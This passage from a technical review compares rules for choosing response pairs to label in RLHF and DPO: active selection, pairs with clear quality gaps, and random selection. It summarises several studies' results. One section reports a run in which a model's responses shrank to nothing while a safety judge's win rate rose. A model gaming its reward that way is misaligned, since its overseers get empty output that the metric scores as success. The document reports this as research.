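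In a small simulation with two features, D-optimal design often compared many points with a single anchor. The resulting comparison graph contains structures like the stars described earlier, but they arise from the features rather than from a fixed plan.

The experiment used the same reward models to label the pairs and to evaluate the results, so it measures how efficiently each rule recovers another model's preferences. Those preferences are probably easier to express in terms of a language model's features than people's preferences are. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs informative features. If the features barely distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, D-optimal design cannot target pairs that differ in accuracy.

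### When the goal is to predict the winner

Zhao and Jun object that D-optimal and G-optimal designs are meant to reduce uncertainty about the size of the reward gap between two responses, even when it is already clear which response is better. They want to predict the winner of every pair, so they would label only pairs whose confidence interval for the gap still includes zero, as in the first section's example. Dueling-bandit rules are instead meant to find the best responses, and they underperform in tests covered in the next section.

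Their simpler, greedy method applies this idea by scoring each pair as half the width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated gap. It then requests a label for the pair with the highest score. The table shows the scores for the two intervals from the first section and a third pair.

| Pair | Confidence interval for the gap | Half-width | Estimated gap | Half-width minus size of estimated gap |
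|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | −1 to 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

Selecting the pair with the widest interval would give A, and selecting the pair with the smallest estimated gap would give B. Zhao and Jun's rule gives C, because C's interval would have to shrink the most before the winner was clear.

Their full method plans what share of the labels each pair should receive. It minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

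√(zᵀH⁻¹z) / |gap|,

where H is calculated like M above but weights each pair by its share of the labels. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated gap. G-optimal design minimises the largest numerator alone. Dividing by the gap means that the estimate for a pair with a small gap must be more precise.

The analysis assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the score is a weighted sum of known features, and that no pair is an exact tie. The true gaps are unknown, so the method estimates them in rounds, dropping pairs from its target set once their estimated gaps are large enough. It then collects new labels for all the pairs from these rounds, because its confidence formula applies only when the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier answers. As printed, the procedure uses about twice as many labels as the rounds alone.

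Zhao and Jun illustrate the potential saving in labels with an example of d pairs that share no features. One pair has a small gap of ε, and the rest have a much larger gap of 1 point. A G-optimal method spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels to identify every winner. The greedy rule stops labelling the easier pairs once their winners are clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the G-optimal method and 200 for the greedy rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

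About half of those 200 units of effort go to a single pair on which annotators split 52.5% to 47.5%. It would take about 1,600 labels just to place its gap two standard errors from zero. If the reward model ranked the pair wrongly, it would choose a response only 0.1 points worse than the alternative. Zhao and Jun's objective gives this mistake the same weight as a mistake on a pair with a clear gap, and no number of labels would resolve an exact tie. A later section considers whether labels on near-ties help in practice.

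### Zhao and Jun's experiments

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule by replaying human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model fixed and trained only a linear scoring layer on top, adding 50 labels at a time. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the greedy rule predicted the remaining labels more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved slowly. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly but eventually became competitive.

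The paper attributes D-optimal design's later weakness to its ignoring the labels. But the paper's formula for D-optimal design includes p(1 − p) at the current estimate, which depends on the labels, so the reason for the weakness is unclear. A February 2026 version of the paper also includes two datasets labeled by GPT-4, UltraFeedback and Nectar. The greedy rule led throughout on UltraFeedback. On Nectar it led early, but later, picking the smallest gaps performed about as well.

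To test whether more accurate predictions lead to better choices, they generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The trained reward model picked one response per prompt, and two larger reward models scored the picks. The greedy rule outperformed all five alternatives at each of three annotation budgets, although some confidence intervals included zero. The reported percentages divide the greedy rule's advantage by the alternative's gain over choosing a response at random. If an alternative gains 0.20 points and the greedy rule gains 0.22, the difference of 0.02 points is reported as a 10% improvement.

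The full method was tested only in a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features. The gaps were between 0.61 and 1 point for 60 of the pairs and below 0.1 for the other 40. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, the full method had established the winner of more pairs than any alternative. Picking the pairs with the smallest gaps did much worse than the other methods. In all 40 close pairs, the two responses differed in nearly the same way, so concentrating on those pairs left the reward model uncertain about the other features.

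These budgets amount to about 100 and 200 labels per pair, whereas most preference datasets have one. The method tested also differed from the one in the proofs. The printed formula would require more than 4 million labels for the initial phase alone in this simulation, but the practical version used 75. The experiment supports focusing on unclear winners but does not confirm the theoretical guarantee at realistic budgets.

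### Selecting pairs for DPO

DPO scores responses using the language model's own probabilities, so a selection rule can use these scores directly. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first keep the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that its probability is spread over many possible responses. They then generate a pair of responses to each of these prompts and label the pairs with the largest predicted gaps between the two responses' scores.

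The second step favours pairs on which the model is most certain about the winner, the opposite of most rules in this section. Muldrew and colleagues want to find cases where the model is confidently wrong, since these produce the largest training updates. But a label that agrees with a confident prediction hardly changes the model, while a near-tie gives an update of about 0.5 whichever response wins. For a predicted gap of 4 points, the average update is larger than that only if labels contradict the model more than half the time. If we average the squared updates instead, as Fisher information does, the threshold is about 26%.

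Muldrew and colleagues expect such mistakes to be common early in training. But at the very start, the model is identical to the reference model, so every predicted gap is zero and the second step cannot distinguish between pairs. Later, when the model is usually right, many of the surprising labels may be annotation errors. If the model and the annotator are each right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, half of their disagreements come from the annotator's mistakes, and training on each of those labels pushes the model hard in the wrong direction.

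Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the pairs in their experiments, which covered summarisation and the sentiment of the model's writing. They chose it partly for its consistency. When they asked for labels twice on 50 pairs, GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%. With language models of about 1 billion parameters, active selection improved win rates, also judged by GPT-4, by 1% to 6% on average. Less consistent human labels could reduce this modest benefit, because the rule selects pairs on which a labelling error has a large effect.

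*ActiveDPO* (2025) also alternates between selection and DPO training. In each round, the latest model generates several pairs of responses to every prompt, so the selection rule can choose among pairs for the same prompt as well as among prompts. Human annotators then label the selected batch. Generating more candidates takes more computing time but requires no extra labels. The extra candidates help only if the selection rule works, and a later section describes a negative result for active selection in online DPO.

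### Training a different model on the selected pairs

Developers often keep preference labels after replacing the model used to select the pairs. They may want to reuse those labels with a new language model, but pairs that were informative for one model may be less useful for another.

D-optimal design has some protection against this problem. Suppose the new model represents responses by "warmth plus sources" and "warmth minus sources" instead of the two original features. Both models can express the same scores, and any batch of labels raises the determinant by the same percentage for both. A problem arises if the new model can represent something the old one could not. For example, if the old features did not show whether a piece of code runs, D-optimal design would not have selected for pairs in which one response runs and the other doesn't. Random selection would have included those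 pairs at their usual rate.

Selecting pairs that the reward model ranks confidently but wrongly depends even more on which model is used. The new model may already rank a pair correctly by 4 points when the old model ranked it wrongly by 4, and training the new model on that pair's label would hardly change it.

The main experiments by Shen and colleagues and by Zhao and Jun train the same kind of reward model that selected the pairs, so they do not test whether the pairs are also useful for training other kinds. A programme could test this by training one model of a different kind on the selected pairs and another of that same kind on an equal number of random pairs. If the selected pairs gave no advantage, the programme could choose more of its future pairs at random. It could also use random pairs kept out of training to check whether the selecting model's confidence matched its accuracy.

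## Choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality

Most of the selection rules in the previous section choose pairs for the information their labels provide, so they avoid pairs whose winner the reward model can already predict. But preference pairs are also training examples. DPO trains the language model on the text of both responses, and a pair with one good and one poor response indicates how the model should change. This is the main argument for choosing pairs with a clear difference in quality, even though their labels are predictable.

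The DPO loss gives this argument some support. At the start of training, every label pushes the model's score gap with a strength of 0.5. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the average push towards it is 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p), or p − 0.5. This is 0 for an exact tie, because labels in opposite directions cancel. It is 0.38 for a true gap of 2 points and 0.48 for a gap of 4. The advantage of clearer pairs shrinks as the model learns to score the better response higher.

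### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training a model on a pair of responses that differ in quality can improve it even when neither response is better than what the model already writes. Imitating only the better response in such a pair would make the model worse or, at best, not help.

The first test of this used a feature that can be counted, the number of bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond the better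 example, which would be a problem if the preferred responses were longer instead of more accurate.

The main experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter model. Its preference data cover 271,000 prompts, with responses from much larger models and scores from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but had one small model write all the preferred responses and an even smaller model from the same family write all the rejected ones. They used no human annotators or AI judge.

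| Preference data for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs with GPT-4o scores | 63.0 |

About a third of the 6.2-point gain from the best small pair comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. Without that benchmark, the small pair and the original data still tie at 66.1, compared with 61.7 for the starting model.

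The small models were weaker than the starting model only on average. On the MATH benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 and the starting model 31.2, so the improvement in mathematics could have come from seeing better solutions. IFEval, a test of instruction following, provides better evidence because the Qwen model scored lower than the starting model there (64.0 against 71.3), and the trained model still reached 78.6.

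Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for every possible pairing of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between paired responses rose to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse, and during training it became less likely to produce either response in a pair. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

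*What Matters in Data for DPO?* instead emphasises the quality of the preferred response, and argues that making the rejected one worse has limited benefit once the two differ enough. The levelling-off at 0.55 points fits the claim about rejected responses. But Geng and colleagues also found little benefit from improving the preferred responses beyond the trained model's level.

Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to an ideal vector. Training moves the student along the difference between the stronger and the weaker teacher's vectors. Writing a for the cosine of each model's angle to the ideal, the useful part of this movement is proportional to

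(a of stronger teacher − a of weaker teacher) × (1 − a² of student).

The rest of the difference is error, which does harm when it reinforces the student's mistakes. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so this rarely happens. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy would improve a student with 80% accuracy. The useful part is about 14 times smaller for a student with 95% accuracy. The result also assumes that the teachers' errors are random, but language models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

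### Larger gaps in other training recipes

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using mathematics problems. Widening the gap in ability between the two models that wrote the responses hardly changed results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and coding. An AI judge also rated the reasoning in each response on five qualities, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in these ratings matched or outperformed training on all 16,500. Selecting those pairs required the judge to rate the responses first, so this method reduces the number of training examples but not the number of judgements.

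Another experiment by Lee and colleagues raises doubts about what the model learns from such pairs, because training it to prefer an incorrect solution to a correct one still improved its mathematics results slightly. Scores ranged from 71.9% to 73.0% across all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions, compared with about 71.1% before training. The researchers conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning.

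Developers use these pairs in full training recipes. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes combining pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT, because the two produced complementary gains. But a clear gap in quality does not guarantee an improvement. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on pairs from a large and a small Qwen model lowered benchmark accuracy at first, and helped only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance work between parts of their model.

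### How ActiveUltraFeedback looks for a gap

Choosing the same two models for every prompt produces a gap on average, but the small model sometimes writes the better response. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, instead predicts the gap separately for each prompt. It works through the prompts in batches of 64:

1. Thirty language models from 12 families, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each write a response to every prompt.
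2. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on a frozen reward model, estimates each response's score. The spread of their predictions sets a plausible range around the estimate.
3. A selection rule chooses one of the 435 possible pairs for each prompt.
4. An AI judge labels that pair.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

Suppose there are only four responses to a prompt, with these estimates:

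| Response | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

The first of the two new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each response from its plausible range and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest score. If both rounds pick the same response, it repeats the second round. Here it would choose A and D about three-quarters of the time, and B and D otherwise. Because the scores are drawn at random, DRTS occasionally picks uncertain responses such as B.

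DeltaUCB is deterministic. For every ordered pair, it subtracts the bottom of one response's range from the top of the other's, and it chooses the pair with the largest difference. This optimistic gap is 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5 for A and D and 5.5 for B and D, so DeltaUCB chooses B and D.

The paper compares these rules with three from research on dueling bandits, the problem of choosing which two options to compare next when each comparison reveals only a winner:

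- InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest range of plausible win probabilities.
- Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws random scores twice and takes the highest response each time, repeating the second draw until it gets a different response.
- MaxMinLCB finds the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then pairs it with the rival that gives it that worst case.

All three would choose A and B in this example. Comparing them helps identify the best response, but DPO could end up training on two good answers that differ little.

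### Results with an AI judge

The researchers used about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on the pairs from each rule, and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained separate reward models and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows gains over the base scores, which were 0.506 for the mean of the four tests and 0.290 for RewardBench 2. It also shows the judge's average scores for the selected responses.

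| Selection rule | Gain in four-test mean | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Score of preferred response | Score of rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 | 4.52 | 3.56 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 | 3.67 | 3.16 |
| DTS | 0.023 | 0.224 | 4.86 | 4.58 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 | 4.86 | 4.68 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 | 4.75 | 1.97 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 | 4.71 | 2.11 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 | 4.93 | 1.61 |
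| Qwen 3 32B always preferred to 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 | 4.55 | 2.92 |

The researchers count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 in the four-test mean or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. On the four tests, DRTS and DeltaUCB do not differ significantly. Both beat random selection by a wide margin, but the fixed Qwen pairing beats both of them. On RewardBench 2, InfoMax does not differ significantly from random selection or from DRTS. DeltaUCB beats every other rule, and the fixed pairing is far behind.

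DPO also needed fewer labels with the new rules. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with these rules gave better results than training on 60,000 randomly selected pairs. Reward models improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback data.

DTS and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as they were designed to, but their rejected responses were nearly as good as their preferred ones, so DPO trained the model to avoid text that the judge rated above 4.5 out of 5. DTS had better preferred responses than DRTS but less than a fifth of DRTS's gain, which suggests that high-quality preferred responses are not enough. InfoMax also produced small gaps in quality, but because it chose mostly responses from small, older models, whose erratic quality made their scores hard to predict.

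The size of the quality gap does not fully explain the results either. Judging all 30 responses and pairing the best with the worst gave the largest gap but a smaller gain than the fixed Qwen pairing, whose gap was half as large.

Clear gaps in quality also require some poor responses. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models reduced the mean gain from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. A programme that collects responses only from its latest model might therefore find few such gaps.

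### How secure the gains are

AlpacaEval 2 strongly affects the four-test mean. Without it, the gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for the fixed pairing, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. Clear-gap pairs still do best, but DRTS now leads instead of the fixed pairing.

The advantage on RewardBench 2 is less certain. When the researchers repeated selection and training with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 0.277 and DeltaUCB 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs. The gains on the four tests were also lower, at 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, but still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

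Tuning may explain some of the drop. The researchers tried 12 settings for each rule that used the ensemble, and chose the best separately for DPO and for RewardBench 2. The two gains in a row of the table can therefore come from different sets of pairs. Even if the settings made no real difference, the best of 12 runs would score about 0.04 above average on RewardBench 2 by luck, assuming the spread seen for DRTS. A programme with human annotators could not easily repeat this search, because each setting selects different pairs and would need new labels.

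The researchers could try so many settings because they had already generated and scored all of the more than 1.8 million candidate responses. Generating them took about 600 GPU-hours and scoring them took another 600, while the selection loop took 32. In practice, a programme would need judgements on only two responses per prompt, but it would still have to generate all 30. The researchers list deciding which models to query as a priority for future work.

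An AI judge, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, scored each response separately for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labeled the better one. The same pair therefore always gets the same label, even when the two scores differ by a fraction of a point. People would be less consistent on such close pairs, which might make DTS and MaxMinLCB do even worse. But people might also disagree with the judge about which gaps are clear. In the researchers' check on AlpacaEval 2 data, the judge agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

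### Whether a predictable gap needs a human label

If a programme can predict the better response from the models' sizes, it may not need to pay annotators to confirm it. Geng and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o relabel their best small-model pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels, so relabelling brought no overall benefit.

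*ActiveUltraFeedback* responds that fixed pairing works well only for DPO. Reward models trained on fixed pairs gained just 0.100 on RewardBench 2, and between 0.085 and 0.153 with three other sets of prompts. Fixed pairing also did worse than random selection with two alternatives to DPO. With IPO, which aims to maximise the win rate against a fixed model, fixed pairing gained 0.098, random selection 0.123 and DRTS 0.158. With SimPO, which adjusts scores for response length, the gains were 0.145, 0.166 and 0.181. The researchers blame the lack of variety in responses from only two models. However, DRTS's lead over random selection with SimPO is only about as large as the variation between training runs.

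Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, offer a more specific explanation. When one model always writes the preferred response, any habit that distinguishes it from the other model helps to predict the label. If the two models use some feature with frequencies p₁ and p₂, guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

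1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2.

For example, if the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, choosing the response with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, picks the larger model's response 80% of the time. Adding more prompts does not weaken this shortcut, because the new pairs follow the same pattern.

The responses in their experiments contained such shortcuts. Qwen 3 4B wrote a longer response than the 0.6B model for 82% of prompts. Two OLMo 2 models wrote responses of similar length, but on school mathematics problems a simple classifier could largely tell them apart by formatting alone. Responses from another pair of models were perfectly separable.

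Curci and colleagues then compared fixed pairings with a dataset in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models. The judged data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairings lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 5.0 points from a fixed Qwen pairing and 4.8 from judged data. The studies used different models to write the responses and different training settings, so the reason for the conflict is unclear.

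Using more models weakens the shortcut even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores and always preferred the response from the higher tier. This worked better than the average fixed pairing for three of the four models they trained, but still much worse than judged data. They did not remove the stylistic differences directly, so they have only indirect evidence that those differences caused the poor results.

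These findings suggest that human labels are most useful when they might contradict a prediction based on which model wrote each response. If annotators agree with the predicted winner 95% of the time, a label gives at most 0.29 bits of information about the winner on average. A programme could have people label a random sample of its clear-gap pairs and check agreement separately for each subject and language. It could then label the remaining pairs automatically where people almost always agree with the prediction. The prediction cannot safely replace human judgement where people often disagree with it, as they might on specialist questions that a larger model answers fluently but wrongly.

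## Choosing pairs at random

Random selection gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being labelled. It needs no reward model or uncertainty estimate, so labelling can begin at once and annotators never wait for a model to retrain. Most studies include it only as a baseline, but it has advantages that their results do not measure.

### What random selection offers

Every active rule depends on a model's predictions, so when the model is confidently wrong, the rule can skip the pairs that would correct it. Suppose a reward model scores the longer response much higher in 5% of pairs, and annotators would choose the shorter one in all of them. A random batch of 1,000 pairs will contain about 50 of these. A rule that skips pairs whose winner the model predicts confidently may choose none of them, leaving the mistake uncorrected.

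Labels on randomly chosen pairs also represent the whole pool. With 1,000 of them, a programme can estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often annotators agree with its reward model. Labels on pairs selected by a rule represent only the kind of pair the rule tends to pick, unless the programme knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the labels to correct for it, as Sargent and colleagues did for adaptive schedules.

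A random dataset also isn't tailored to one model, which matters if other models will train on it later. *ActiveDPO* reports an experiment with two models, made by fine-tuning Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples. Both were then trained with DPO on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the second model its best win rate and the first model its worst. The paper uses this result to argue for choosing pairs to suit the model being trained, but the result also gives a programme that expects to replace its model a reason not to specialise its dataset. The three datasets were clusters of similar examples, though, so the experiment does not show how much a selection rule would reduce a dataset's value to other models.

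### A direct comparison in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained keeps writing new responses for labelling. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples from each of three sources: the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback for general instructions.

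AI judges supplied all the labels. Three of the judges were reward models (the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver), and three were versions of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate, which is how often it preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before DPO. To check for damage, the researchers measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They repeated every run with three random seeds. The table shows six of the 27 combinations of data, model and judge.

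| Data, model and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5 mini | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
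| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.44 | −9.50 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and its average was about 2 points higher, so active selection gave no consistent gain. With the GPT-5 judges, active selection lost all six comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. When GPT-5 or GPT-5 nano labelled pairs for Qwen2.5-7B, active selection produced win rates of about 49% against the starting model, which is no improvement. On harmlessness with GPT-5 mini, active selection scored 0.2 to 1.1 points higher on the benchmarks.

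### Runs that ruined the model

The main exception in favour of active selection is Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With Beaver as the judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.55 points, while active selection raised it by 0.06. With DeBERTa as the judge, random selection lowered it by 12.35 points and active selection by 0.39. The standard deviation across the three random runs with Beaver was 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing.

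Oh and colleagues report such a collapse when Beaver labels the pairs for Gemma-2B. The average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500 while the win rate rose from 50% to more than 70%, so a high win rate means little without the benchmark check. A safety judge may have preferred empty responses because they cannot be harmful.

The researchers suggest that active selection may make training more stable where it is fragile, although it did not do so on UltraFeedback. There, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Across all the data, drops this large occurred in six combinations with random selection and three with active selection. If each drop reflects a single collapsed run, two equally fragile methods would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

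### The active rule behind the result

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, the two-step method from Muldrew and colleagues, which picks high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Their result therefore doesn't cover choosing near-ties, information gain, or D-optimal design.

*ActiveDPO* also found this rule unreliable. The rule did well with Gemma, but with Llama-2 it helped only in the first round on both datasets and then fell behind random selection. The paper attributes this to large predicted gaps being mistakes less often as training goes on.

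Choosing pairs with a large gap worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, but the responses there came from many models of very different ability. In online DPO, both responses come from the same model, and the gap is in that model's own scores, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in quality.

The entropy step may also be flawed. The printed formula sums the uncertainty over a whole response without dividing by its length, so it favours prompts with long answers. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might behave differently. Their experiment used no human annotators, so it cannot show whether people would label the selected pairs more consistently than random ones.

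### Studies in which active selection did better

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind make the largest claim for active selection in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the labels, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The best method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000.

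Most of the methods differed in more than the choice of pairs. Standard RLHF collected all its labels on responses from the starting model, while the best method updated the language model after every 64 labels and then generated new responses. A third method allows a closer test of selection, because it also updated after every 64 labels but chose two of the 16 responses to each prompt at random. The best method instead chose the pair for which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most about the probability that one response would be preferred to the other.

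Random selection with frequent updates did much better than standard RLHF, and active selection did better still, but the paper shows the difference between random and active selection only in a chart. The tenfold saving therefore comes from both newer responses and better selection. A programme that chooses pairs at random would benefit from drawing them from the latest model.

Both online methods also scored the 16 responses with the reward model and trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, without asking for a label on that pair. A programme can therefore collect labels for random pairs and still train on pairs with a clear gap in predicted reward.

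Other studies report smaller or less certain benefits:

- Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.
- *ActiveDPO* selected 50 pairs per round from 3,000 candidates, using reward models trained on human feedback to label the pairs and evaluate the results. Its own rule produced higher-scoring responses than random selection across models and datasets, although in one test the methods performed about equally by the last round.
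- The greedy rule from Zhao and Jun, described earlier, also beat random selection on human labels.
- *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studied a model that scores individual steps of a solution, so its labels are not preference pairs. With 256,000 examples each, training on selected examples gave consistently better results than training on random ones from a pool of more than a million.

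Random pairs also did worse than a Swiss schedule in simulations by Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, however, random pairs worked better for DPO than three of the five active rules. The choice of active rule evidently matters at least as much as the decision to use one.

### The cost of computing a selection

In the experiments by Oh and colleagues, each query-update cycle consisted of generating responses, choosing pairs and training on the new labels. On an H200 GPU, a cycle took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long. Active selection takes longer because it generates extra candidates and calculates their entropy and scores.

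The extra 172 seconds per cycle matter most when labels are cheap. If each cycle labels 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, active selection adds 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label, which costs less than a cent at $10 an hour. That could be more than the cost of a label from a small reward model. But if a human label costs 50 cents, active selection saves money once it reduces the number of labels by more than about 1.5%. With human annotators, a stronger argument for random selection than the overhead is that active selection did not improve the results in this study.

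The overhead also varies between rules. The rule in *ActiveDPO* requires a forward and backward pass through the language model for every candidate, and there are 60 candidates for each pair it selects. Asghari and colleagues added networks that increase the reward model's size by less than 5%, and their random method generated as many responses per prompt as their active one.

### When random pairs are enough

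Random selection works best when the responses differ in content but are close in quality. The table assumes that the reward gaps in a pool follow a normal distribution centred on zero. It compares the average Fisher information that a label on a randomly chosen pair gives about that pair's gap with the information from a label on a pair with equal rewards.

| Standard deviation of the reward gaps | Information from a random label, relative to a tie | Largest possible saving from choosing only ties |
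|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 83% | 17% |
| 2 points | 61% | 39% |
| 4 points | 36% | 64% |

If one model writes all the responses and their quality is similar, a perfect rule for finding ties would save few labels. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that their own result arose because responses from the current model are already informative enough for random pairs to work well.

This calculation leaves out differences in content, and random selection does badly when most responses are near-copies. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify the sentiment of a comment about drinking water. Disagreement within their ensemble was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and highest for the pair "positive" and "Neutral." If 15 of 16 responses say "positive" and one says "neutral", a random pair will contain both answers only 12.5% of the time, compared with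 53% if there are eight of each.

The annotation budget matters most when an important difference is rare. If the difference appears in one pair in 1,000, a random set of 10,000 labels will include about ten examples, but a random set of 500 has a 61% chance of including none. Selection makes little difference when a programme can label 9,000 of its 10,000 pairs, because any two rules will choose mostly the same pairs. A small budget doesn't always favour active selection, because a reward model trained on few labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so random pairs are a sensible first batch even for a programme that plans to use an active rule later.

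Asghari and colleagues instead expect their method's advantage to grow with the budget, and project that one million labels with their method would match a billion with standard RLHF. To get this figure, they extend the standard method's curve to 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had. Because the comparison is with standard RLHF, it does not show that the advantage over random pairs from the latest model would also grow.

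The strength of the starting model may matter too. Oh and colleagues argue that modern models need so little steering that random pairs are sufficient, and *ActiveDPO* notes that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. But the 9-billion-parameter model that benefited from active selection at Google DeepMind was larger than any Oh and colleagues tested. The difference between the two active rules could explain the conflicting results just as well. Oh and colleagues leave open how selection would perform on models of 70 billion parameters or more, whose stronger starting abilities might reduce its benefit further.

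## Whether a near-tie is worth a label

Random selection includes close and clear pairs in the same proportions as the pool. Improving on it means choosing which kind to favour, and the findings conflict. A label on a near-tie provides the most Fisher information about the gap in quality between the two responses, yet several training experiments produced better models after removing close or difficult pairs. Part of the conflict arises because researchers use "close" and "difficult" for different kinds of pair.

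### The cost of settling one pair

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF in which a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap between their scores was 0.0027 points across ten reward models trained on the dataset.

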